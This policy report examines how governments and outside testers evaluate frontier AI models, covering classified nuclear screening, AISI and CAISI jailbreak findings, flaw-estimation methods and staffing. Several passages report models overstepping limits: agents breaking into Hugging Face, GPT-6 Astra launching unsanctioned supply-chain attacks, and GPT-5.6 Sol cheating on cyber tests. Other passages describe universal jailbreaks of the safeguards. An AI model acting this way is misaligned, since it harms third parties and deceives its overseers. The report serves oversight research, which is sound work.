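Testers usually count how long before the public release they got access to a model, but a company can use the model internally long before that. If a company uses a model for six months before releasing it and outsiders test it in the last week, 96% of that time has passed before they see it.

Before a model launches, a thief could steal its weights or an employee could misuse it. The model could also cause harm on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. If it writes code for training its successor or grades the successor's answers, it could pass on a flaw that becomes harder to trace with each generation.

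A pre-release test may also examine the wrong set-up. A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards than the public version and far more permissions, such as the right to change code or run experiments on the company's computers. Testing the public version with an ordinary customer's tools reveals little about the internal set-up.

Proposals for better access often overlook this period. Charnock and colleagues include the rules on employees' use of a model only at their highest access level. Kalkar and colleagues list several stages at which verification could happen, and the earliest is "a model before release".

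Testing every model before anyone at the company uses it would be hard to arrange. Internal use has no launch date, researchers try out unfinished checkpoints all the time, and a 20-day wait for each one would stop their work. A more practical rule might require a test when a checkpoint reaches a set level of capability, or before it receives a major new permission, such as running for long periods without supervision. Embedded evaluators are the outsiders best placed to run these tests, since they are already inside the company when the decision comes up.

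Months of internal use also produce records of what the model did on real work, including when a monitor or an engineer had to stop it. No short test can match this evidence, and an outside tester with one week might learn more from reading the records than from asking the model another thousand questions.

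## What does classified knowledge add to a test?

A government tester with no better access to a model than anyone else may still learn more from its answers, because governments hold secret knowledge about weapons and attacks. Some officials know which steps of a weapons programme are hardest, which facts are still secret, and how hostile states break into networks. Laboratories mostly work from public information.

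OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its 2024 system card for the reasoning model o1. It wrote that its nuclear and radiological tests used no classified or restricted data, so it could not fully assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a comprehensive test would require working with the US Department of Energy.

### Dangerous answers and alarming ones

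A tester without the relevant knowledge could easily misjudge which answers are dangerous. They might flag an answer that describes in a sinister tone how a weapon works but tells the reader nothing that isn't in an encyclopedia. They might also pass an answer that looks like a dull engineering note but solves the problem that had stopped a real programme.

Suppose a project has four steps, all of which must succeed. A group has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three and a 2% chance of completing the fourth, so its overall chance is about 1.5%. A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises this to only 1.6%, while one that raises the chance of completing the hard step to 20% raises it to nearly 15%. Real groups can retry a failed step, but testers still need to know which step is the hard one, and governments have good reasons to keep that secret.

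Classified knowledge can also lead testers to judge a model less dangerous. Models make confident mistakes, and an expert with that knowledge may see that a fluent set of instructions would fail, while a tester with only public sources may have to assume they would work.

Some judgments depend on intelligence about particular states. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set one of its risk thresholds at models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Judging properly whether a model crosses that threshold requires knowing how far such states have got and where they are stuck. Judging hacking risks also requires intelligence, because an attack technique adds less danger if hostile states already use it routinely than if it would get them past defences they have never beaten.

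### How secret knowledge became a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the US nuclear arsenal and works to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It began evaluating Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. Anthropic ran no nuclear tests of its own, according to the Opus 4 system card. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA official Wendin Smith called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for this kind of evaluation.

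Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They then listed indicators that distinguish a possible attempt to develop a nuclear weapon from a harmless conversation about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic. The company used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

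Checking whether the filter worked was difficult because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the filter.

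This worked without giving Anthropic the underlying secrets, because a filter can flag a worrying question without containing the answer. For the same reason, the classifier's score doesn't show how much Claude could help a weapons builder. NNSA's own tests address that, but Anthropic does not publish their results.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 benign ones. Even with no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%, at 95% confidence. Almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If one in a thousand were concerning, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every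 correct alarm.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, and a careful spy would try to disguise their questions as a student's.

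Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, doubts that the filter is needed. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater", arguing that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. But a model without secret documents might still combine scattered public facts into something useful, or help with ordinary engineering that a weapons programme needs. NNSA's unpublished results may show whether Claude can do this. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the filter blocks a real danger or mostly provides reassurance.

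### Testing in classified settings

The relevant classified knowledge is spread across the US government. In November 2024 the institute that became CAISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together the people who have it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency (CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

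TRAINS members develop tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in fields from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. The arrangement makes sense because a weapons scientist may know which answer would be dangerous but not how to get the best performance out of a model, which CAISI's staff are more likely to know. NIST does not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations used classified knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much joint testing has happened.

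A question can be secret if it reveals what the person asking already knows. Testers can't type such a question into a company's ordinary service, so they need the model on computers approved for classified work. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this. The supply of suitable computers is growing. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for data classified as Secret/Restricted Data, which covers information about nuclear weapons. NNSA presented the system as part of its digital modernisation, not specifically as a place to test AI models, but large models need this kind of computing.

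In the UK, AISI does much of this work through partnerships. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI can therefore ask defence scientists whether a model's answer matters without employing experts on every weapon. Developers also use what the institutes learn. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests on Claude Opus 4 and relied partly on risk analysis from AISI and its US counterpart.

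### What secrecy costs

Few people both hold the necessary clearances and know how to test a frontier model. This shortage can slow testing. It can also make the results less accurate, because a cleared expert who writes poor prompts may underestimate what the model can do. Political decisions can make the shortage worse. CISA is one of the agencies building the classified cyber benchmark, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

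Developers may also not find out why their model failed. NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance". More detail could be dangerous, because telling a company which answers are right would confirm secrets. But a developer that knows only that its model did badly on nuclear questions may have to block the whole subject, including for engineering students. The list of indicators was a good compromise, since Anthropic learned what to look for without learning why.

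Outsiders can check even less. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements between NIST and the laboratories did not provide for public transparency about testing. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in September 2026, amid claims that the secret testing framework could hide corruption. Such an allegation is hard to prove, and hard for the agencies to disprove while they keep the framework secret.

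Laboratories keep secrets too. The Norwegian research organisation Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results that Anthropic reported for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes this partly to Anthropic's internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. So moving a test from a government agency to a company doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. Outsiders can at least press a company to publish its methods, but officials could go to prison for disclosing classified ones.

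The government could also use the findings for offence. A test of how well a model can break into a hostile state's network also shows how useful the model could be for the NSA's own spying. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the testing programme. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, notes that in July 2025 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. This doesn't prove that anyone has turned a safety test into a weapons trial, but a developer that hands over a model without safeguards has reason to ask for written limits on the model's use.

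A developer that relies on a single source of secret knowledge can lose access to it for political reasons. If a biosecurity firm stops working with Anthropic, the company can hire another, but it cannot replace the NNSA. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Some government testing survived the dispute. In May, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing".

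### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected to the NSA both shaping the classified cyber benchmark and using it to judge models. It argued that an error could then go unnoticed and affect decisions about real models.

Combining the two jobs has some advantages. People who know which attacks are dangerous are well placed to recognise one in a model's output, and they can update the test quickly when it becomes too easy for models. But outside researchers can't find the mistakes in a secret benchmark, and cyber tests are easy to get wrong, as the cheating in UK AISI's tests shows. There is therefore a strong case for giving somebody else with clearance the right to check the NSA's work.

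The federation would give this job to federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that work for a government sponsor over many years. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and have the secure buildings and technical staff the task requires. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision, as it does when it approves cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

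These centres would be independent of the laboratories, but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose them and already pays them. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in an earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, that a centre's long partnership with its sponsor "ensures alignment with government priorities", though it also credited the centres with objective analysis. They would probably be good at finding a broken task or a scoring error, but they might find it harder to contradict the department about a company it was openly fighting, such as Anthropic in early 2026.

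A centre that only ran the NSA's benchmark could catch a wrong score but not a badly chosen threshold. To catch and report one, it would need to see how the NSA chose the threshold and have the right to record a disagreement where someone outside the Pentagon could read it, such as a congressional committee with clearance. The federation accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost, and calls the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. But those don't extend the order's 30-day limit, so the centres would have to work alongside the NSA instead of after it.

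### Where the experts are mostly outside government

Classified knowledge is most useful in testing models for nuclear risks, because states have kept much of the important information secret for decades. In biology, however, much of the relevant science is published, and many of the people who understand it work in universities, companies and nonprofits.

Anthropic's biological tests of Claude Opus 4 drew on several private organisations. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude scored 25% on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. All the plans contained critical failures.

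Anthropic had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that an increase of five times would add significant risk. The result was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days, and SecureBio supplied several other tests. Anthropic reached a cautious decision largely with private expertise, although government scientists might have known whether Deloitte's grading gave enough weight to the steps that actually stop people.

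Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results from these private tests that it considered too sensitive to publish, but it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Dangerous details can therefore stay private without a formal classification system, and the people who need them don't have to wait for a security clearance.

Classified knowledge probably adds least to tests of whether a model deceives its developers or can automate AI research. The best evidence on those questions is in the laboratories' training records and transcripts, and people at organisations such as METR and Apollo know how to read them. Cybersecurity is somewhere in between. Private security firms learn a lot about attacks by cleaning up after them, but they don't see everything intelligence agencies see. For much of the cybersecurity testing, an agency could follow the nuclear example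 and give outside testers a short list of what to look for, while keeping its sources secret.

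## Do government testers find what laboratories miss?

Government testers have sometimes found serious flaws in systems that laboratories and private firms had tested, including a product that was already public. But laboratories have also found things that outsiders missed, and the published cases don't show which kind of tester is better overall.

### What the institutes found in 2025

AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Those tests mostly measured what the models could do. By 2025 the institutes were spending more time trying to break the developers' safeguards, and in September of that year both companies described the results.

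CAISI's best-documented find was in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, the team found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and to pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

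At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is the clearest published case of a government tester finding something a laboratory had missed, because OpenAI had already shipped the product. Private testers had examined it too. VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, though it also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring. CAISI's team included experts in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. That mix of expertise may have mattered more than CAISI's being a public body, and a private firm could put together the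 same team.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August 2025. It attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others led OpenAI to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its policies. Several flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, so testing the model alone would not have exposed them.

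By the end of the testing, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off its account bans for AISI and let it read the safety monitors' reasoning. Without that help, an attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of the same flaws.

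Both institutes also attacked the filters that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of vulnerability that the institutes found before and after release. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that attack. Anthropic does not say how many vulnerabilities the institutes found, how long the repairs took, or which institute found each one.

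The institutes published very little. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are each a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' posts. The institutes would probably have objected to a false account, but the companies chose which flaws to describe.

### Safeguards that broke within hours

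The system cards of 2026 reflect less well on the developer. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured version.

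Other outside red teamers had attacked the same model's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified. That doesn't show whether the launch version would have blocked AISI's.

GPT-5.6, released more widely in July, offers the best side-by-side comparison so far, because three kinds of tester attacked its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated in-house search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 80 years on one chip. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after further fixes.

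Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. AISI found universal jailbreaks for the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks with no apparent loss of skill. OpenAI worked to block the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

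Access doesn't obviously explain AISI's success, because the private testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the filters classified their attempts. But AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which may have helped. OpenAI didn't publish how many jailbreaks the four firms found or how serious they were. The firms may have found just as many as AISI, so we can't conclude that a few skilled people at AISI outdid them and a huge automated search.

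| System tested | Government tester | Notable access | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Two flaws; combined attack worked about 50% of the time | Within one business day |
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | AISI | Prototypes, monitors' reasoning, account bans switched off | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | Repeated fixes over about three months |
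| Safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | CAISI and AISI | Versions from unprotected to fully protected, filter scores | Several kinds of vulnerability | Patches and one redesign; times not published |
| Cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, 2026 | AISI | Near-final version | Universal jailbreak in six hours | Updated, but AISI couldn't verify the final version |
| Cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6, 2026 | AISI | Monitor's reasoning, exact policies, live filter results | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Reported attacks addressed by launch; AISI expected similar ones |

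Only the first row gives a precise repair time. Conventional software flaws are often quicker to fix than universal jailbreaks, which tend to have close variants.

### When the results disagree

OpenAI and AISI reached quite different conclusions about how GPT-6 Astra behaves. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

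AISI tested Astra before its release and published the results 25 days after. The tests followed up several incidents in which models had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, including one of AISI's own, described in its *Incident Report*. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI instructed the model only to complete a cyber evaluation and used other AI models to simulate everything it interacted with. Astra attacked without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, in 29.2% of simulations according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

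Both results can be right. Suppose 99% of a model's work is ordinary coding and 1% is cyber evaluation. If serious misbehaviour falls from 2% to 1% in coding but rises from 10% to 29% in cyber evaluations, the overall rate still drops, from about 2.1% to 1.3%. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so its figure is weak evidence of how often a customer's copy would succeed.

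OpenAI's broader claim was still easy to misread. A company that relied on it might have used Astra for the kind of task where AISI saw it behave worse. The 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Government testing can produce less alarming results than other testing. AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol attempting to cheat in 12% of its cyber samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own tests of coding tasks, however, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. METR detected so much cheating by Sol that it didn't trust its own estimate of the model's time horizon. Someone who saw only AISI's cheating figures would have thought the problem was easing.

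An in-house team also got Astra to do more than an outside specialist did. Irregular, the private cybersecurity tester, saw the model break into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into any fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and let it work for long periods without guidance. It broke into the official release of a widely used browser and took control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold, a conclusion that would have been much harder to justify from Irregular's results alone.

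The same thing happened with Astra's safeguards. OpenAI's in-house search, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. Four private organisations found none that met OpenAI's criteria, but they had less information and may have been attacking a version that OpenAI had already repaired. OpenAI's account of this jailbreak testing includes no results from a government institute, so we cannot tell whether AISI would have broken these safeguards within hours too.

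### Why the cases don't settle the comparison

Companies have more reason to write about flaws they fixed than about flaws they couldn't fix or tests that found nothing. The public knows the details of only a few of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. The record also leaves out what testers might have found in tests that never took place. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that without early access to Mythos 5.1, AISI missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

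The order of testing also makes government testers look more effective than they are. Laboratories usually test first and fix what they find, often without announcing it, so anything a government team finds afterwards is something the laboratory missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and two equally good teams can each find half of the remaining flaws. The first team finds 50, and the developer fixes them. The second team then finds 25 that the first missed. If the teams had tested in the opposite order, whichever went second would still have found 25 flaws that the other had missed.

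Testers' access and time also vary from case to case. AISI had about three months with OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, while FAR.AI had 40 hours with ChatGPT Agent. In Anthropic's experience, long collaborations uncover more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations, and public bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, bring in a larger and more varied set of findings. A government team that works with a developer for months may therefore look better than a private firm partly because it had more time.

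Finding many flaws also doesn't show that a team found most of them. AISI's dozen or more reports could cover nearly all the weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, or a small fraction.

For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network, deliberately planted no route for an attacker, and had the security design carefully reviewed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in that the review had missed.

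### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Engineers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws remain in a system after two teams have tested it.

Suppose team A finds 20 flaws. Team B tests the same version separately and finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. Team A therefore found 10 of B's 15 flaws, or two-thirds. If A is equally good at finding the rest, its 20 flaws are two-thirds of the total, which gives

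*N* = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The teams found 25 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. About ten flaws would remain if the teams had shared eight, and two if they had shared twelve.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the teams' successes are independent. Two teams that read the same research, use the same tools and hire from the same places will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Their large overlap makes the search look more complete than it was. In the example, suppose the system also has 30 flaws of a kind that neither team knows how to look for. The lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same, but the true total would be 60, with 35 flaws undiscovered instead of five.

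Blind spots don't have to be total to have this effect. Imagine a system with 50 conventional software flaws and 50 flaws in how the model interprets requests. Each team finds half of the kind it knows well and a tenth of the other kind, so each finds 30 on average. Much depends on whether the teams specialise in the same kind:

| | Both teams know the same kind | Each team knows a different kind |
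|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by both | 13 | 5 |
| Different flaws found in total | 47 | 55 |
| Estimated total | About 69 | 180 |
| Estimated flaws remaining | About 22 | 125 |
| Flaws really remaining | 53 | 45 |

The similar teams find fewer flaws than the different teams but get a more reassuring estimate, while the different teams' small overlap makes their estimate far too high. For a developer deciding whom to invite, a second team that finds different flaws is more useful than an equally skilled one that finds the same flaws. Government testers could find different flaws because they know about real attackers, but a government team recruited from the leading laboratories might miss many of the same flaws the laboratories miss.

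Nobody can run this calculation on the published cases, because no company has released both the in-house and the government lists of flaws for the same version of a system. Even with both lists, someone would have to decide whether two similar jailbreaks count as one flaw or two, and that choice could substantially change the result.

### What a fair trial would look like

In a fair trial, an in-house team, a private firm and a government institute would test the same model and safeguards at the same time, with equal access, working hours and computing budgets. The developer would change nothing until all of them had finished. Ideally, several teams of each kind would take part, since strong results from one team at AISI wouldn't show that governments in general are good at red-teaming.

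An outside group would first plant flaws in the copy and keep the list secret, even from the developer's testers. It might weaken a filter for one subject, give an agent a permission it shouldn't have, or train the model to misbehave in an unusual setting. The flaws should cover several fields, so that the trial doesn't just reward the team that knows the most about hacking. Some teams should also get copies with nothing planted, to measure how often they report problems that aren't real.

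Planting flaws gives the trial a known number to find, which published cases lack. It also helps to estimate how many natural flaws there are. If a team finds eight of ten planted flaws and 24 natural ones, it has probably found about 80% of the natural flaws, which would put their total at about 30. This works only if planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. Planted flaws may be easier, because people tend to plant flaws they already know how to detect. Basing them on flaws that past testers missed would help.

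Judges would score the reports without knowing who wrote them. All teams would use the same form, and an editor would remove clues such as references to an institute's own tests. The judges would agree beforehand on what counts as a separate flaw and how to rate its severity. The published scores would include every team's results, good or bad, but omit the details of unfixed flaws.

The trial would have to be large. If one team found 14 of 20 planted flaws and another found 10, the difference could easily be luck. AISI's tests show how much small samples can vary. On the 32-step simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts in the results published in April and two of ten in those published in July. Telling a 70% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly 90 flaws per team, assuming the results are independent. Organisers could spread the flaws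 over several models and combine the results.

Equal access removes some of the real differences between testers. An in-house team is useful partly because it can see everything, and a government team may bring secrets it can't share with the other teams. The organisers should run the trial twice, on fresh copies with new planted flaws. In the first round, every team would have the same access, so that their skill could be compared. In the second, each team would have the access, information and time it normally gets. A government would learn more from the second round about whether its institute adds anything to the laboratories' own testing.

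## Who has enough skilled testers?

A government institute can add to the laboratories' testing only if it has enough skilled testers. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which may be enough for the most important models. CAISI has far fewer people and much less money. METR is well funded, but it wants to run many more evaluations than it can now.

### The skills a campaign needs

To test whether a model can break into a company's network, a machine learning engineer has to connect the model to its tools and keep it working through a long task. A security researcher has to build a realistic network and judge whether the attack would work outside the test. Someone should also know what criminals and hostile states can already do. A biological test needs a biologist who knows where laboratory work tends to go wrong.

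Someone then has to read what the model did. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. In its job notice for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for strong software engineers who can debug unfamiliar systems and spot bugs in transcripts. Ideally they would also write well, manage projects and get on with the laboratories.

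Few people combine these skills, because each takes years to learn. METR (2026) wanted an engineer with at least eight years' experience with cloud systems to run its testing infrastructure. Frontier models are only a few years old, and many of the people who know them best learned about them inside the laboratories.

Institutes therefore build mixed teams, like the one at CAISI that broke into ChatGPT Agent. These teams also need good managers. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who can turn vague research questions into workable plans and recommend stopping work that isn't succeeding.

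### Staff, money and pay

UK AISI gives its budget as £66 million a year, or about $89 million. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of its usual budget.

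CAISI received $10 million of the money Congress gave NIST for 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan helps explain why published comparisons of CAISI's and AISI's budgets differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times and AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's.

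| | Staff | Money | Pay for technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's, by Transformer's estimate | About $15 million in 2026 | About $195,000, by IFP's assumption |
| METR | Between 51 and 200 | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months | $286,000 to $503,000 for an evaluator |
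| In-house teams | Rarely published | Rarely published | Probably similar to METR's, plus company shares |

METR's headcount is the least certain figure, since it comes from a size bracket on the jobs site Simplify.

AISI's highest salary on this scale is worth about as much as the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200, which IFP assumes for a technical post at CAISI. METR's evaluators start at almost 50% more. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers a security engineer up to $579,000. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", so they roughly indicate what in-house testers earn before shares.

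AISI narrows the gap a little with a pension contribution of nearly 29% of base salary, but at the top level almost half the pay is a technical allowance that doesn't count towards the pension.

Many people in Washington agree that CAISI needs more money. The president asked for $27 million in his 2027 budget. IFP thinks a minimal version of the agency would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it, $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

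In June a House committee advanced his bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, a procedural rule limited the bill's funding to $20 million, which is less than the president had requested.

### Moves between laboratories and governments

Several of the institutes' best-known staff came from laboratories. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. Between them, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

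Governments have had trouble keeping senior people. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would stay on as AISI's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Chris Fall, who took over CAISI after Collin Burns's four days in charge, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent head in November, and ABC News reported that other staff had left too.

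None of these departures shows that the institutes are losing large numbers of staff to higher private pay. But the news mostly covers senior appointments and rarely reports on an engineer who leaves AISI for twice the salary, so the problem could be worse than the known cases suggest.

### How many testers would it take?

If a thorough campaign put 12 testers on each of four risk areas for three weeks, it would take 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 tester-weeks per model. Testing 20 major models a year would take 2,880 tester-weeks, or about 65 full-time testers working 44 weeks each, not counting any time for research.

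The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Tester-weeks a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,880 | 65 |
| Four weeks per model, about the European code's 20 business days | 3,840 | 87 |
| Forty major models a year | 5,760 | 131 |
| Six testers per risk area | 1,440 | 33 |
| Software does half the work in a tenth of the time | 1,584 | 36 |

Automation only partly reduces the need for skilled testers. If software did half the work instantly, the other half would still need about 33 people. Automated tests also produce more transcripts for someone to check. AI agents can do some of the checking, but not yet reliably, as the Hugging Face investigation showed.

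By current standards, 144 tester-weeks is generous. The METR employee who found new flaws in Anthropic's monitoring worked for only three weeks, although that exercise covered just one part of one company's systems.

AISI could find 65 testers, but they would be up to two-thirds of its technical staff, who also study alignment, human influence and ways to make society more resilient. CAISI could not afford that many. IFP estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so 65 would cost nearly $23 million. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing or other expenses. The $27 million that the president requested would cover all 65 but leave little for other work.

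The calculation also assumes that models arrive far enough apart that their testing campaigns don't overlap. Each campaign needs 48 people at once, so two overlapping campaigns would need 96, and a team of 65 couldn't fully staff both.

### One hub or several teams?

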